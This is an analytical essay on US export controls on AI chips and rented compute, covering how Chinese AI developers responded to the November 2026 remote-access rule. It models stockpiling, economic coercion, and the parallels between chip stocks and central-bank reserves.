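China's foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and promised to take necessary measures, which it did not specify. Singapore said it was studying the rule and had talked to US officials about ways to give its companies trusted access. It has reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

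Within days, bankers were reconsidering plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to supply ByteDance with computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Aolani said it was working to remain compliant. The law firm Katten warned in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule could affect data centres' financiers as well as their operators. If a lender withdraws, a project can stop even if BIS would have granted the licence.

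Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to the person who described its operations to Reuters. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. That is an internal worst-case estimate, and BIS may still license some of the data centres Moonshot uses.

Zhipu's delay is harder to blame on the rule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expected anti-distillation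 efforts to have an effect sooner because they interfere with refining existing models, whereas limits on remote access would mainly hurt the long initial training of new ones.

Computing power was already scarce before November. Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions in July and limited use of its models in October. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more of its chips for training. Any comparison of release dates before and after the rule would need to allow for this existing shortage.

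Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe, but the 12 million TPP limit applies there too, so a contract would need to be small enough to fall within the limit, or the operator would need a licence. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were also exploring access in Europe and the United States through local entities with no obvious ties to China. Hiding a Chinese customer from a European operator to avoid the limit would be evasion.

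Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and services to Chinese products (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. None of the companies had decided how much to move, because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centre capacity.

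On 1 December BIS published guidance that confirmed the February deadline and case-by-case review for some existing operators, according to VOA. Chinese chipmakers may struggle for now to replace the compute that developers rent abroad. The same rule made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and TSMC suspended some of their orders in November. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If it succeeds, other developers will have better evidence that they can train a large model without renting Nvidia chips. However, Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted.

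## How expecting a control changes its effect

Advance warning weakens some export controls far more than others. Chinese companies could stockpile memory before the December 2024 control, but they could not stockpile rented computing time before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Warning can even strengthen a control if sellers leave the market before buyers have what they need.

### When one more chip is worth buying early

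A company can buy an accelerator now at price c or wait a year. There is a chance p that a control will stop the purchase before the year ends, in which case an extra chip will be worth v to the company. If it buys now, it pays a year's interest, i, as a share of the price, and h for storage and insurance. The chip also loses a share d of its value over the year as better ones come out.

If no control arrives, the company has wasted c × (i + d) + h, because it could have bought the same performance later for less. If a control does arrive, the early purchase leaves the company better off by v − c × (1 + i) − h. Buying early pays on average when:

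p > (c × (i + d) + h) / (v − c × (1 − d))

An H20 costs roughly $12,000. Assuming interest of 5 per cent, storage costs of $400 and a 25 per cent loss of value, a company that buys early loses $4,000 per chip if no control comes. If a shortage would make the chip worth $24,000, buying early is worthwhile once the company puts the chance of a control above 27 per cent. If a shortage would triple the chip's value, as it seems to have done to asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China, a 15 per cent chance is enough.

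Loss of value is the largest cost in this example. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo (2026) describes impressive growth in the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's data centre chips, so a stored chip soon competes with much better ones. But the loss falls mainly on a buyer who wrongly expected a control. If the control comes and also covers the newer chips, the buyer cannot get them, and its old chip keeps more of its value.

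A company with enough power and space will run its chips instead of storing them. If a chip earns $3,000 in the extra year, buying early costs only $1,000 if no control follows, and the chance of a control needed to justify the purchase falls from 27 to 7 per cent. If the chip earns more than $4,000, the company would buy it now even without the threat of a control, as part of its ordinary growth.

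The condition also determines how many chips a company buys, since each extra chip is worth less than the one before. At a 30 per cent chance of a control, the company in the example buys every chip that would be worth at least $22,300 in a shortage. At 60 per cent, the cut-off falls to $15,700. Once officials publish the rule and its starting date, the chance is close to 100 per cent and the cut-off is $13,000. A company that bought cautiously on rumours would therefore buy most heavily between the announcement and the deadline, if it could get deliveries.

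A shortage of a part can cost far more than the missing parts themselves. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, Elliott and Jackson (2025) calculate that a 5 per cent fall in productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits would cost about $25 billion in the long run, once buyers and makers had adjusted. In the short run, a 5 per cent shortage would cost about $250 billion, because it would stop 5 per cent of the production of finished goods worth $5 trillion.

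High-bandwidth memory costs little compared with the accelerators that need it. Buyers reportedly paid $1 billion or more for the last 7 million stacks, which implies about $150 each, or $1,200 for the eight stacks in Huawei's Ascend 910C. If lacking them would keep Huawei from finishing an accelerator worth $12,000 more than its other parts, a 4 per cent chance of a control would justify buying them early, assuming the same percentages for interest, storage and loss of value. This is one reason to expect more stockpiling of memory than of finished accelerators.

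### How long a stock lasts

Months of cover usually assume a constant need. For accelerators, the need is the number of chips a company wants to install each month. Installed chips keep working, so a company whose stock runs out keeps its computing power but can no longer add to it. If a stock would last S months at today's rate and the monthly need multiplies by G each year, it lasts:

months = 12 × ln(1 + S × ln G / 12) / ln G

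A 12-month supply therefore lasts about nine months if need doubles each year. The illustrative table also includes the case where a supplier delivers only part of a 12-month order before the control takes effect.

| Share of order delivered | Constant need, months | Need doubles each year, months | Need quadruples each year, months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 12.0 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
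| 50% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Growth in a buyer's need matters less when its stock is small, because the stock runs out before the need has risen much. If a buyer gets only a quarter of its order, the stock lasts less than two weeks longer with constant need than with quadrupling need. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received less than half of the H20s they asked for in early 2025, so incomplete delivery probably shortened their supply by more months than growth did.

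A company that wants its chip stockpile to last a full year has to allow for growth in its needs. If need doubles each year, it must buy 17 months' worth at the current rate, and if need quadruples, 26 months' worth. Partial substitutes make a stockpile last much longer. If Chinese chips meet half of a doubling need throughout, a stock of foreign chips worth 12 months at the current rate lasts 15 months instead of nine. Chinese output would also have to double each year for this to work.

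### Effects that weaken a control and effects that strengthen it

The most obvious effect of a stockpile is to delay the shortage. Elliott and Jackson point out that stocks run out quickly, while new sources of supply can take months or years to appear. A stock therefore covers part of the most damaging period, when buyers have lost the old supply and cannot yet replace it. A nine-month stock cuts the shortage from 24 months to 15 if substitutes take two years to arrive, and prevents it if they take six months.

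How much this weakens the control depends on the control's purpose. A government that wants to hold back a rival for decades loses little from a nine-month delay, but one that wants its own developers to stay ahead for the next year or two may lose most of the benefit.

Models trained during the delay make part of the loss in the control's effect permanent. When the stock is gone, the developer still has the finished models, its engineers' experience and any customers it has won. Rivals' newer models reduce the value of the old ones, but a later control cannot undo the training. DeepSeek gained in a similar way from High-Flyer's A100s.

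Expecting a control also encourages investment in substitutes. Kooi models preparation for a conflict with China over Taiwan and finds that semiconductors are among the most valuable industries to bring home. Kooi estimates that China's rise and the growth of trade increased the value of such reshoring more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017. Much the same reasoning applies to a country that expects to lose American chips. Switching to substitutes is costly from the start, so the threat of a control does some harm before the control exists, but the control does less harm once the substitutes work.

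Sellers who withdraw before a control takes effect strengthen it by making the shortage start sooner. In November 2026, shortly before BIS published its remote access rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that limit, a site with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the rule allows without a licence. Nvidia was also under pressure over Megaspeed, so it may have been responding to that scandal more than to the expected rule.

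Egorov and colleagues find that trade with Russia fell further ahead of the 2023 sanctions than ahead of those imposed in 2022. Over the same period, the effect on goods that governments never sanctioned became weaker. Both changes would make sense if exporters had become better at guessing which goods were next, since by 2023 they had more past decisions to learn from. However, Egorov and colleagues warn that governments may have saved the most sensitive goods for later.

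Buyers of rented compute could do little to delay the shortage. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that rented clusters made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third (equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s) of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. If this supply would otherwise double every year, losing a third of it would set China back by seven months of growth, close to the six months in the article's title. A nine-month stockpile of chips would have let Chinese developers put off most of that setback until the following summer.

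ChinaTalk's estimates are unsettled. In April it estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. The setback would also be smaller if BIS granted many licences or did not enforce the rule, which ChinaTalk considered an open question after Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia.

### Threats that come with a demand

The effects above matter most when a government wants to deny chips to a rival regardless of what the rival does. A government can also threaten a control to win a concession. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as threatening or acting to disrupt exchange unless the target gives in to a stated political demand. Most US chip controls on China don't fit this definition well, because they came with no demand that China could meet to have them lifted. The UAE's bargain over chips and investment fits it better.

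Drezner's theory turns on how much conflict the two sides expect in future. A government that expects frequent disputes with its target is readier to impose sanctions, even at some cost to itself. But the target is also less willing to give in, because a concession today would weaken its position and its reputation in the next dispute. Between friendly countries the target worries less about this, so it weighs the demand mainly against the immediate cost of refusing. Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more the target would lose than the country making the threat:

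| Difference in losses | Few future conflicts expected | Frequent future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Losses are closer together | No threat | Minor concessions |

Two cases from the early 1990s illustrate the argument. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq refused to leave Kuwait. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close ally, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements. Two cases are weak evidence, but Drezner (1998) also tested the theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and reported strong support.

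The chip cases are roughly consistent with the idea that a state's response to controls depends on how much conflict it expects. The UAE expected to remain a partner of the United States and depended heavily on American chips, and G42 gave up Huawei equipment. China expects more disputes, and it responded to the threat of controls largely by stockpiling and supporting its own suppliers. But China is also much larger and has a chip industry to support, so expecting conflict is only one possible reason for the difference.

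Successful threats are hard to see in data on sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that targets that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so before the sanctions begin, so most successes should end at the threat stage. Successful preparation is hard to see for a similar reason, because if a country prepares so well that nobody threatens it, researchers have no episode to count.

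### When preparation removes the leverage

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a dominant country's power over a target by how much worse off the target would be if it refused a demand and lost access to the dominant country's supplies than if it complied. Suppose a country gets $10 billion of benefits a year with access to American chips and $4 billion without it. The United States can then demand concessions worth up to $6 billion a year. If domestic chips raise the country's benefits without American chips to $7 billion, the United States can demand only $3 billion, and the country will refuse a demand that would cost it $5 billion.

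Preparation removes the leverage behind a particular demand once the country would lose less from a cut-off than from complying, so the country does not have to replace everything it imports. A stockpile reduces the loss only while it lasts, and a patient government can keep up the pressure until it runs out. A stockpile is enough by itself if the dispute ends or substitutes are ready before then.

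Even a small alternative supply can make a large difference when one country controls nearly all of an input. Clayton and colleagues argue that controlling 95 per cent of it gives much more power than controlling 85 per cent. A standard formula for substitution shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that account for a share s of its spending on an input, its effective cost rises by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1 / (e − 1))

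The number e measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier with another. If e is 3, losing 85 per cent of supply multiplies the cost by 2.6, while losing 95 per cent multiplies it by about 4.5. A ten-point difference matters far less when the loss is smaller, and going from 40 to 50 per cent raises the multiplier only from 1.3 to 1.4. The first working alternative to Nvidia is therefore very valuable to China, even if it remains a poor one.

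Most countries would need a lot of preparation to reverse the balance of power with the United States. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one country would inflict more than four times the loss it suffered. The United States would inflict more than it suffered against all 79 partners, including China. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity, against roughly 1 per cent or less for the United States. These are short-run losses from ending all trade, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a ban on one product, where a target may have more room to prepare.

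Preparing can be worthwhile even when it makes a country poorer. Becko and O'Connor's *Strategic Resilience* models a small country that expects a larger partner to use tariffs to extract concessions on matters other than trade. When their disagreement is fairly small, the small country subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. When it is somewhat larger, the country adds subsidies that worsen its terms of trade, because they prevent the coercion. When the disagreement is very large, the country no longer pays for this protection, presumably because it would refuse the demands anyway.

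Next Big Idea Club's *What Every Country Needs to Survive a Trade War* argues that an adversary may not bother to cut off supplies to a country with a large enough stockpile. This is plausible when the adversary wants a concession. But if it wants to keep the buyer from having the goods, a growing stockpile is a reason to act sooner. Early buying can then help cause the control that buyers feared. The H20 cut-off came while huge rush orders were outstanding, although the timing alone does not show that the orders caused it.

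Whether a government pressures companies or other governments also matters. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of the United States trying to stop ASML from selling machines to China by pressing either ASML or the Dutch government. It also considers European companies that give up Huawei equipment, which becomes less useful to the remaining users as others leave. Each company considers only its own loss, while a government would also count the losses to others, so companies may give in to less pressure than a government would. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases countered this weakness by stopping individual companies from returning to Nvidia to the detriment of Chinese chipmakers.

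### How the design of a rule changes the response

Under the usual American procedure, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. The remote access rule was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect without taking comments first. According to WilmerHale, the comment period was to begin only when the rule took effect, and National Law Review gives its last day as 19 January 2027. If BIS had proposed the rule and taken four months to finish it, and suppliers could have doubled their usual deliveries in that time, buyers could have stockpiled four extra months' worth of chips.

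Buyers can still buy on rumours when a rule takes effect immediately. ChinaTalk calls the November rule "long-delayed" and says that policy experts had called for it throughout the previous year. But buyers had no period in which they knew the exact text and were sure that it would bind them. Under the buying condition above, the most purchases become worthwhile during such a period.

Skipping public comment before publication makes a rule's text rougher. Although ChinaTalk strongly supports the rule, it found "rough patches" in it and expected BIS to clarify whether Chinese companies could keep renting from data centres inside the United States. Earlier comments might have exposed such gaps, but they would also have shown Chinese companies where to find them.

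A savings clause encourages companies to make the transactions it protects. The 30-day clause of November 2026 left almost no time for new orders, but a clause that honoured every contract signed before publication would encourage companies to sign large contracts when they heard rumours of a control. A company could reserve chips with a deposit of perhaps 10 per cent rather than the full price, so even a small chance of a control would justify the expense. BIS could protect ordinary trade without creating this incentive by capping deliveries at each buyer's usual monthly volume, though it would need reliable records of past sales.

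The threshold affects what buyers rush to get. A narrow, exact limit lets them buy everything just below it, and lets Nvidia design chips like the A800 and H20 to fit. In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size, to try to make the limit harder to design around. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" of chips that stayed below the new limit but seemed to defeat its purpose. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting these chips, and BIS could restrict them later.

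Buyers can see from a grey zone which chips they may lose next, which raises p and encourages them to buy those chips early. But a grey zone also makes sellers more careful about building products for China and gives BIS advance notice of unusual orders. A broad threshold leaves fewer good chips to stock up on, but it covers more trade that the government doesn't want to stop. The 2023 rules extended licensing to 43 countries, and BIS had to add temporary licences for some companies headquartered in less sensitive places.

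Policy reversals make buyers less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose officials have leaked five draft controls and imposed only one. A buyer that judges the next leak by that record sees a 20 per cent chance that the control will be imposed, below the 27 per cent needed to make early buying worthwhile in the first example. It does not stock up, so a control that does arrive will hurt it more. Sellers that doubt the warning also keep selling, and developers that doubt it postpone moving to other chips, so a threat that is never carried out has less effect.

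The AI Diffusion Rule probably had this effect on some companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) stresses that the rule was withdrawn in May 2025 without a successor, but that BIS's legal powers remained intact. Companies could reasonably have seen the withdrawal as either the end of the policy or a pause. BIS's later claim about past rentals makes suppliers more cautious instead. A supplier that takes the claim seriously will avoid doubtful sales, even where current advice allows them. This strengthens controls beyond their text but also makes official advice less useful to companies that want to comply.

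### Surprise or predictability

Surprise controls are most justified for goods that are easy to store, hard to replace and quickly available. High-bandwidth memory met all three conditions in December 2024, when buyers acquired about a year's supply in the few weeks between the control's announcement and the compliance date. If the control had taken effect immediately, it would have stopped most of those purchases with little downside for the US government. When goods have a long order queue, buyers can get much less with a month's notice, unless a supplier already has stock to sell.

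Surprise controls work even better against services that customers cannot store. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in 2026 the US government told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Foreign customers could not stockpile access because the models ran on Anthropic's computers. But the letter covered allies as well as rivals. Foreign access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

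Allies may respond to such shocks by reducing their dependence. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues' paper on fragmentation, each country subsidises its own alternative and restricts the dominant country's service so heavily that they all stop using it. Every country would be better off with neither the coercion nor the defences. The dominant country gains if it can commit to limits on coercion, because others then keep using its service and it keeps some power over them.

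That model concerns financial services, which become more useful as more institutions join the same system. Nvidia's CUDA software has a similar advantage, since developers gain from using the platform that others write for. The argument for restraint therefore plausibly extends to chips. However, Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power comes mainly from finance, and nobody seems to have measured how much a surprise chip control reduces allied purchases in later years. China has less reason than allies to believe an American promise of restraint, so predictability would do more to keep allies buying American chips than to slow China's switch to substitutes.

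Uncertainty about future controls also costs suppliers and data centre operators money. Suppose an operator in Malaysia sees a 10 per cent chance each year of a rule that would cost it half of that year's revenue. Its expected loss is 5 per cent of its revenue each year, so it will build less or charge all its customers more, including American ones. Chipmakers can lose heavily too, as Nvidia did on the H20. A government that wants companies to invest in trusted data centres abroad has to weigh these costs against the stockpiling that a surprise control would prevent.

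Companies also need time to set up procedures for duties that involve their buyers' customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must check whom a foreign data centre serves and must now also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. Giving suppliers a few months to comply would not let anyone stockpile more chips, provided that the licence requirement for shipments already applied.

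The November rule partly followed this division, taking effect immediately for most new shipments and giving existing data centres 90 days. But ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not stated what factors it will use to decide licence applications. Publishing them would help operators plan without giving anyone more time to stock up. It would also show allied governments what their companies have to do to keep access to American chips.

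## Where chip supply differs from sovereign finance

A freeze on reserves stops a central bank from using assets it already owns, so the bank prepares mainly by moving those assets somewhere safer. An export control stops future deliveries but usually leaves delivered chips working, so a company prepares by getting as many chips as it can before the control takes effect. Accelerators also lose value, need upkeep and come from very few suppliers, so a stockpile of them is a poor equivalent to a gold reserve. The evidence on reserves is still useful for chips, mostly because it shows how slowly institutions change what they hold and how exposed they remain when they prepare only partly.

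| Feature | Gold at home | Foreign bonds | Accelerators at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value over time | Follows the market price | Earn interest | Usually falls as better chips appear |
| Time to get $10 billion's worth | Days to buy, months to bring home | Hours or days | Months, sometimes over a year |
| Suppliers | Any owner willing to sell | Many governments, few major currencies | One dominant designer and one main foundry |
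| Limit on purchases | Price | Price | Factory output |
| Custody | The owner | Foreign institutions | The owner |
| Upkeep | A vault | Access to payment systems | Power, cooling, repairs and software |
| What outsiders can see | Most holdings, though some purchases go unreported | Totals, but often not currencies | Very little |
| Who decides | A central bank | A central bank | Many competing companies |

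### How fast accelerators lose value

*To Store or To Regenerate* (2026) estimates, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, that the price of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one.

Second-hand prices show a similar decline over longer periods. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), an Nvidia A100 that cost $12,000 at its launch in May 2020 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, an average loss of 27 per cent a year. The V100, launched two years earlier, fell from $10,000 to $60, or 48 per cent a year. Chips lose value faster as they age, so a three-year-old chip may keep more of its value than these averages suggest.

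Chips can keep working long after they have lost most of their value. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its processors intensively for five to six years and then for several more years on lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

A shortage can interrupt the decline in a chip's rent. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. But rents on one-year contracts, which are usually lower, had already begun to rise, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In September, the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the four-year-old H100's rent at $3.28, about half that of the newer B200.

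These rents bear on a dispute about how long chips last. Financial analysts had criticised data centre companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, which they thought too long. By October 2026, every chip tracked by the venture capital firm a16z rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than a steady six-year decline would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That supports the six-year estimate, but only for a period of shortage. The shortage showed signs of easing in late November, when SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

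The evidence on resale prices is less consistent. Barkr's own resale price index rose 18 per cent between July 2024 and March 2026. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes used H100s selling for up to $50,000 in mid-2024, after which the price dropped sharply. The index adjusts for quality and may cover a different mix of chips, so both could be right.

### Buying and moving $10 billion

A central bank could buy $10 billion of gold within days, since that is about 7 per cent of one day's trading in London. The same sum is about 9 per cent of what Nvidia earned from data centres in its latest quarter. Bringing the gold home takes longer than buying it. Germany took about four years, from 2013 to 2017, to bring back its 674 tonnes, according to Bindseil and colleagues. At $4,000 an ounce, $10 billion buys about 78 tonnes, which would have taken almost six months at Germany's pace, though a government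 that feared a freeze would presumably move faster.

A chip buyer can wait that long just for delivery. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that new Blackwell installations would not be ready until June or July, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In July, the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported that the best accelerators and HBM were sold out through the end of the year. The wait can be even longer for a chip designed to meet US limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which would take Nvidia at least two years to make at the rate it could reportedly manage in 2027.

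A central bank can buy gold from existing owners, who may sell if the price is high enough, so it can add to its reserves even though mines increase the gold above ground by only about 1.7 per cent a year. Accelerators are harder to buy this way, because most owners need them for their own work or have rented them out. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers were renewing their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the rental market.

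The November 2026 rule on remote access brought some used chips onto the market. An unusually large number of B300s went on sale as South-East Asian operators reduced their exposure to Chinese customers, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully import them, so the surplus mainly helped buyers elsewhere.

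The number of suppliers matters most when a buyer wants to replace one of them. A central bank can exchange dollars for euros, yen, yuan or gold within days. Chinese companies that want to replace Nvidia's accelerators depend on China's chip industry. Tom's Hardware expects that industry to supply up to 3.5 million chips in 2026, including about 1 million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million. Even if every Chinese chip were as good as Nvidia's, at least 30 per cent of demand would go unmet, or at least half without the chips made abroad.

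### Who can see the stock and who controls it

Most central banks publish the size of their reserves, but companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they hold. Prices are also hard to find, because the vast majority of compute deals are private, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US rental prices for four Nvidia accelerators, which can show when the market is tight but not who has been stockpiling them.

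The US government knows more than the public about both markets. It has confidential records of foreign governments' purchases of US assets, and it can ask Nvidia about its customers. Nvidia now requires South-East Asian data centres to use its tracking system if they want to join its partner programme. A chip buyer may therefore be able to hide its preparations from researchers but not from the US government, although smuggled chips are harder for everyone to count.

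A company that keeps accelerators in storage falls behind competitors that use theirs, whereas a central bank can keep gold in a vault for decades without losing business to another central bank. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, models this by assuming that, in addition to ordinary wear, a company's AI capital loses value faster the further the company falls behind the market leader.

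A country's chips also belong to competing companies. A central bank can use its reserves to support the whole economy, but ByteDance's chips do not help DeepSeek unless ByteDance agrees to share them or rent them out. A country may have enough chips in total while some of its developers run short.

### Three ways to hold $10 billion

Suppose a state fund spends $10 billion on gold stored at home, foreign bonds or accelerators. The bonds pay 4 per cent a year. The accelerators are 250,000 B200s at $40,000 each, the 2025 price in *To Store or To Regenerate*, and their resale value falls by 30 per cent a year. They run 70 per cent of the time and earn $2 an hour after electricity, buildings, servers and other costs. The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, but the $2 figure allows for those costs and for falling rents. In the last column, a freeze or ban begins just after the purchase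 and lasts all three years.

| Holding | After three years with no control | After three years under a freeze or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at home | $10 billion if the price is unchanged, $7.5 billion if it falls by a quarter | The same, less any discount that buyers demand |
| Foreign bonds | $11.2 billion | Nothing the fund can spend until the freeze ends |
| Accelerators in use | $3.4 billion of chips and $9.2 billion of earnings | At least as much, if the chips stay in service |
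| Accelerators in storage | $3.4 billion | More than $3.4 billion if chips become scarce |

In quiet years, the chips outperform the bonds only if they earn more than about $1.70 an hour. Chips in storage lose two-thirds of their value. The estimate of $3.4 billion for their remaining value is also uncertain. A steady six-year decline would leave $5 billion, while the three-year write-off in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a cost model for running AI, would leave nothing. That model also sets annual maintenance at 3 per cent of the purchase price, which would be $300 million for this fund, whereas gold needs only storage and insurance.

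A freeze affects the bonds most. Arvai and colleagues model sanctions as a loss of 30 per cent of the bonds' value, which would leave $7.9 billion. But the fund could not spend any of that in an emergency during the freeze. If the freeze reached only half of the bonds, roughly as with Russia's reserves, the fund would have $5.6 billion to spend.

A ban can raise the value of chips already delivered. In late 2026, resellers in China were asking roughly $3 million for a server with eight B300s, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites the South China Morning Post. If the fund's three-year-old chips sold for three times the foreign price, they would be worth about $10.3 billion. But the Chinese B300 prices come from a small smuggling trade, and a fund trying to sell 250,000 chips at once would get much less.

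The US ban on B300s in China also does not explain all of the price increase there. The ban was in force throughout, yet the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million a year later. Over roughly the same period, B300 rents outside China rose by about 70 per cent before easing, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

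These results assume that the chips arrive before the ban. Chinese companies seem to have received about 40 per cent of their H20 orders in early 2025. At that rate, the fund would have 100,000 chips and, if the seller refunded the rest, $6 billion in cash, but it would lack the computing power it wanted. By contrast, a central bank whose bonds are frozen cannot pay for what it needs, even if other sellers have it.

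### Rented compute, chipmaking machines and gold

Rented compute resembles reserves in foreign custody in that both depend on a foreign institution continuing to carry out the customer's instructions. But a frozen bond still belongs to its owner, while a data centre that cuts off a tenant rents the chips to someone else. The Business Times reported that after the November rule, data centres in Asia began offering American customers the capacity they had planned to rent to Chinese companies. The B300's rent fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. If Washington relaxes the rule, Chinese developers will have to compete for that capacity again.

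A renter usually has less money at risk than a bondholder because it pays for computing time as it goes, but large advance payments increase the amount at risk. According to Tom's Hardware, a source told CNBC that Moonshot faced a proposal to pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. The more a renter pays in advance, the more it depends on a refund if the operator has to cut off its access.

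Chips that a Chinese company owns abroad are a closer match for reserves in foreign custody, because the company keeps legal title but may lose the use of them. However, chips lose more of their value during a freeze. Arvai and colleagues take five to six years as a typical length for one. After five years, a government bond still pays what it promised, but a chip losing 30 per cent of its value a year would be worth only a sixth of its original price.

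Chipmaking machines are productive capital, so their nearest equivalent in state finance is an export industry that earns foreign currency, rather than a reserve of that currency. A machine can produce many times its own value in chips, but it needs materials, trained engineers and the manufacturer's spare parts. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly a ban on servicing would reduce its output. Estimates of how long China's stockpiled machines will last are therefore less certain than estimates for its stockpiled memory chips, which sit in storage until someone uses them.

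A Chinese company that installs Huawei accelerators gives up some convenience for safety, much like a central bank that keeps its gold at home. But gold is easier to sell, because it has buyers all over the world and few customers outside China want Huawei's accelerators.

### Which lessons carry over

Central banks respond slowly to political risk. In the model of Arvai and colleagues, a foreign investor raises the gold share of its portfolio by about 5 percentage points as soon as the world turns from calm to tense. In their data on actual reserves, the gold share rose by less than 1 percentage point over the three years after a typical increase in geopolitical risk. The model's shock is larger, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how slowly central banks respond, but they clearly do not reorganise their reserves every time tension rises.

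Companies are slow to leave Nvidia too, but for different reasons. A central bank can sell bonds in a day but may prefer to keep them because they earn interest and are easy to use. A company that wants to change suppliers immediately may still need months to adapt its software and get enough chips. The evidence from reserves is therefore a fair guide to how fast companies change suppliers, but a poor guide to how fast they buy before controls take effect. Companies can act much faster when a supplier has goods ready, as they did with HBM in December 2024.

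Russia had moved money out of dollars but remained heavily exposed, because governments that joined the freeze could still reach much of that money. Chinese developers were in a similar position in November 2026. They had stocks of chips at home, but ChinaTalk estimated that they rented about a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. The number of chips a company has bought in advance can therefore be a misleading measure of its safety. The share of its work that would stop if the control took effect tomorrow is a more useful one.

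Advice to diversify is harder to apply to chips than to reserves. A central bank that spreads its reserves among several issuers loses less if only one of them imposes a freeze. A chip buyer that spreads its orders among several companies, as G42 does, can still be exposed to a single government. To reduce that exposure, it needs suppliers that can manage without American technology, and building them takes years of investment that switching currencies does not require.

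### Insurance or an input to production

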